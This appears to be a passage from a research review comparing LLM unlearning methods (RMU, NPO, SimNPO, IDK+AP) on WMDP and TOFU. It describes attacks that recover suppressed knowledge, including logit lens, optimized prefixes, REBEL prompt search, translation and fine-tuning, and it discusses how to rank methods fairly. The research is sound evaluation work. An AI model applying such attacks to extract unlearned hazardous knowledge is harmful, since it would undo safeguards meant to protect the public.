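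The logit lens test moved RMU from last place to first, though NPO still ranked above the refusal-trained model. The logit lens takes the activations at an intermediate layer and calculates which answer letter they make most likely. At the best layer, it got 31.8% of the answers right from RMU, 38.6% from NPO and 48.2% from the refusal-trained model. RMU looks the most thorough here because the lens reads the activations without removing RMU's noise. This difference in ranking comes from how the test works, so it would remain even if every tester used the same models and a perfect search.

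### Why studies reverse each other's order

Diamant and colleagues attacked the same Zephyr-7B version of RMU as Łucki and colleagues, using the latter's published search code, but got the opposite order for RMU and NPO.

| Biology score with optimized prefix | RMU | NPO | RMU minus NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 53.9% | 46.0% | +7.9 |
| Diamant and colleagues | 36.4% | 51.7% | −15.3 |

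The difference between the methods changed by 23.2 points, and RMU accounts for 17.5 of them. The RMU model was the same, so the likely cause is the search or the prompt format.

The other 5.7 points come from NPO, for which the two studies did use different models. Łucki and colleagues trained their own on multiple-choice questions that a GPT model had written from the WMDP documents, and it scores 52.1% on MMLU. Diamant and colleagues downloaded a published model, which scores 42.3%. Training on questions in the same format as the test may have suppressed the answers more thoroughly in that format.

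The highest known score is 53.9% for RMU and 51.7% for NPO. This gap is about one standard error, so on this evidence the two methods are tied.

Changing the base model can change the ranking of methods as much as changing the research group. In Diamant and colleagues' biology results, the same prefix attack ranks the methods, from most to least robust, as RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO, OrthoGrad on Llama-3-8B and as RMU, SimNPO, OrthoGrad, ELM, NPO on Zephyr-7B. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.2, or −0.6 without RMU.

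The Zephyr and Llama models differ in more than their base model, because the team downloaded most of the Zephyr models and trained most of the Llama models itself. Models made with the same method can have very different settings. For RMU, the retain term had a weight of 1,200 in Li and colleagues' Zephyr model, 90 in Che and colleagues' Llama model, and apparently only 5 in the biology model that Diamant and colleagues trained from Llama. The strength of the noise differed too. Diamant and colleagues' model lost 20 points on MMLU, and Che and colleagues' model lost 5.

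Rybak and colleagues found that the ranking of NPO and SimNPO reversed between data sets. REBEL, their automated search for wordings, succeeded on 60% of WMDP questions against NPO and 33% against SimNPO. On TOFU, it succeeded on 36% against NPO and 60% against SimNPO. Sampling error can't explain either gap, even though the WMDP test had only 100 questions.

They also fine-tuned both WMDP models on a small amount of forgotten data for 1,000 steps, and the two relearned at similar rates. They conclude that neither relearning nor the standard forgetting scores reliably predict what prompts can recover. The claim about relearning is based on only one pair of models and one data set. The WMDP gap is also doubtful, because the SimNPO model seemed to answer B to every question.

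Their TOFU evidence is stronger than they suggest. They call the standard scores of NPO and SimNPO broadly similar, but NPO left the true answers with an average probability of 0.29, and SimNPO left them with only 0.06. SimNPO looked better on this measure but leaked far more under attack. Across the five TOFU methods for which they report both figures, the rank correlation between remaining probability and leakage under REBEL is about −0.1.

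The results conflict more for IDK+AP, which trains a model to answer "I don't know" while protecting its normal answers to other questions. Fan and colleagues found that prompt attacks hardly affected it, but Rybak and colleagues recovered 93% from a WMDP model that they list as IDKNLL in a table and call "IDK, AP" in the text. That model came from the Michigan State University lab behind the twelve-method benchmark, so the two groups may have attacked the same model. REBEL's WMDP prompts can contain hints, so the 93% could reflect how well the model uses hints, whereas Fan and colleagues' result reflects how well it resists optimized text.

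The most effective attacks also differ between studies. Doshi and Stickland found that translation and five-shot prompting worked best of the attacks they tested, whereas Che and colleagues dropped translation and long runs of examples because they kept failing. The scoring could explain the difference, because Doshi and Stickland's rule favors any prompt that gets the model to reply with a letter.

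### Different questions leak from different methods

Gupta and colleagues correlated the leakage scores of four TOFU models across 320 combinations of a question and a type of attack. The correlation was 0.29 between SimNPO and RMU, 0.19 between AltPO and RMU, and 0.12 between NPO and SimNPO. The other three pairs were between −0.02 and 0.04. Even at 0.29, one model's scores account for only about 8% of the variation in the other's. The low correlation between NPO and SimNPO is surprising because their losses are so alike.

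Taken at face value, the models expose different facts about the same two authors. But errors by the judge also lower a correlation. If a share $R$ of the variation in each model's scores reflects real leakage and the rest is random error, then

$$r_{observed} = R \times r_{true}$$

If $R$ were 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.29 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.58. The audit of ten replies is far too small to estimate $R$. If people scored a few hundred replies, we could tell how much of the disagreement between the models is real.

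Low correlations also make rankings less precise. Testing two methods on the same questions normally helps, because hard questions lower both scores together. If each score has a standard error $s$ and the results have a correlation $r$, the standard error of the difference is

$$s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

If two methods' results on the same questions have a correlation of $r = 0.8$, the standard error of the difference between their leak rates is less than half of what it would be with no correlation. At $r = 0.1$, using the same questions hardly reduces it. With that weaker correlation and a single type of attack on 40 questions, two methods that leak about 75% of the time would have to differ by about 18 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Averaged over all eight types of attack, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO are within 2.5 points of each other.

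### What a fair ranking has to hold fixed

A fair comparison needs the same base model, forget set and retain set for every method. It also needs the same kind of weight update, since using LoRA may affect the result as much as the choice of loss does. Training with each method several times, using different random seeds, would show how much its score varies by chance.

The harder requirement is to match how much the models have forgotten. Ranking methods by the points an attack gains favours those that removed little, because little is left to recover, while ranking by final accuracy favours those that ruined the model. Fan and colleagues trained RMU, SimNPO and DPO at several settings and plotted forgetting against usefulness for each, without an attack. RMU had the better trade-off while usefulness stayed reasonably high, and SimNPO removed more knowledge but lost more usefulness. Drawing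 the same curves with accuracy under attack would let a tester compare methods at the same loss of usefulness.

The ranking should exclude models that are broken or have barely unlearned. Dorna and colleagues do this in the robustness analysis of *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a common platform for unlearning methods and metrics, by keeping only models that are still useful and have substantially unlearned. To identify these models, the tester needs written answers, harmless questions on neighbouring topics and letter counts as well as general exam scores.

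For a fair ranking, the tester needs to put equal effort into attacking each method, which takes more than running the same number of steps. A prompt search designed to overcome refusals gives RMU an unfair advantage, so the tester should adapt the search to each method and check that it works on a model that others have already attacked successfully. The ranking should also list each model's score without an attack, and the scores of the original and control models under the same prompts.

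Doshi and Stickland also checked whether their models' answers were better than random. For a model that answers $m$ four-option questions with accuracy $p$, a standard test of this kind uses

$$z = \frac{p - 0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / m}}$$

A model that gets 30% of 890 answers right has $z = 3.4$, which practically rules out random guessing. Test-taking habits could explain the score, though, so a tester still needs the control model.

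The number of questions limits how fine a ranking can be. When two models score near 30% on all 1,273 biology questions, their true scores must differ by about five points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, unless the models tend to get the same questions right. Methods with scores closer than that should be ranked as tied. Publishing the result for every question would let others calculate the error properly and see whether two methods leak the same facts.

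The rankings for different attackers should stay separate. Fan and colleagues average each method's ranks for prompts, training on the forget set and unrelated training into one robustness ranking. IDK+AP beats DPO in that ranking, although it comes last of all twelve methods in their ranking of forgetting and usefulness. Two-thirds of the average comes from fine-tuning, so it is of little use to a company that never releases its weights. It is also of little use to a developer of open models, because a good prompt score can offset a bad fine-tuning score.
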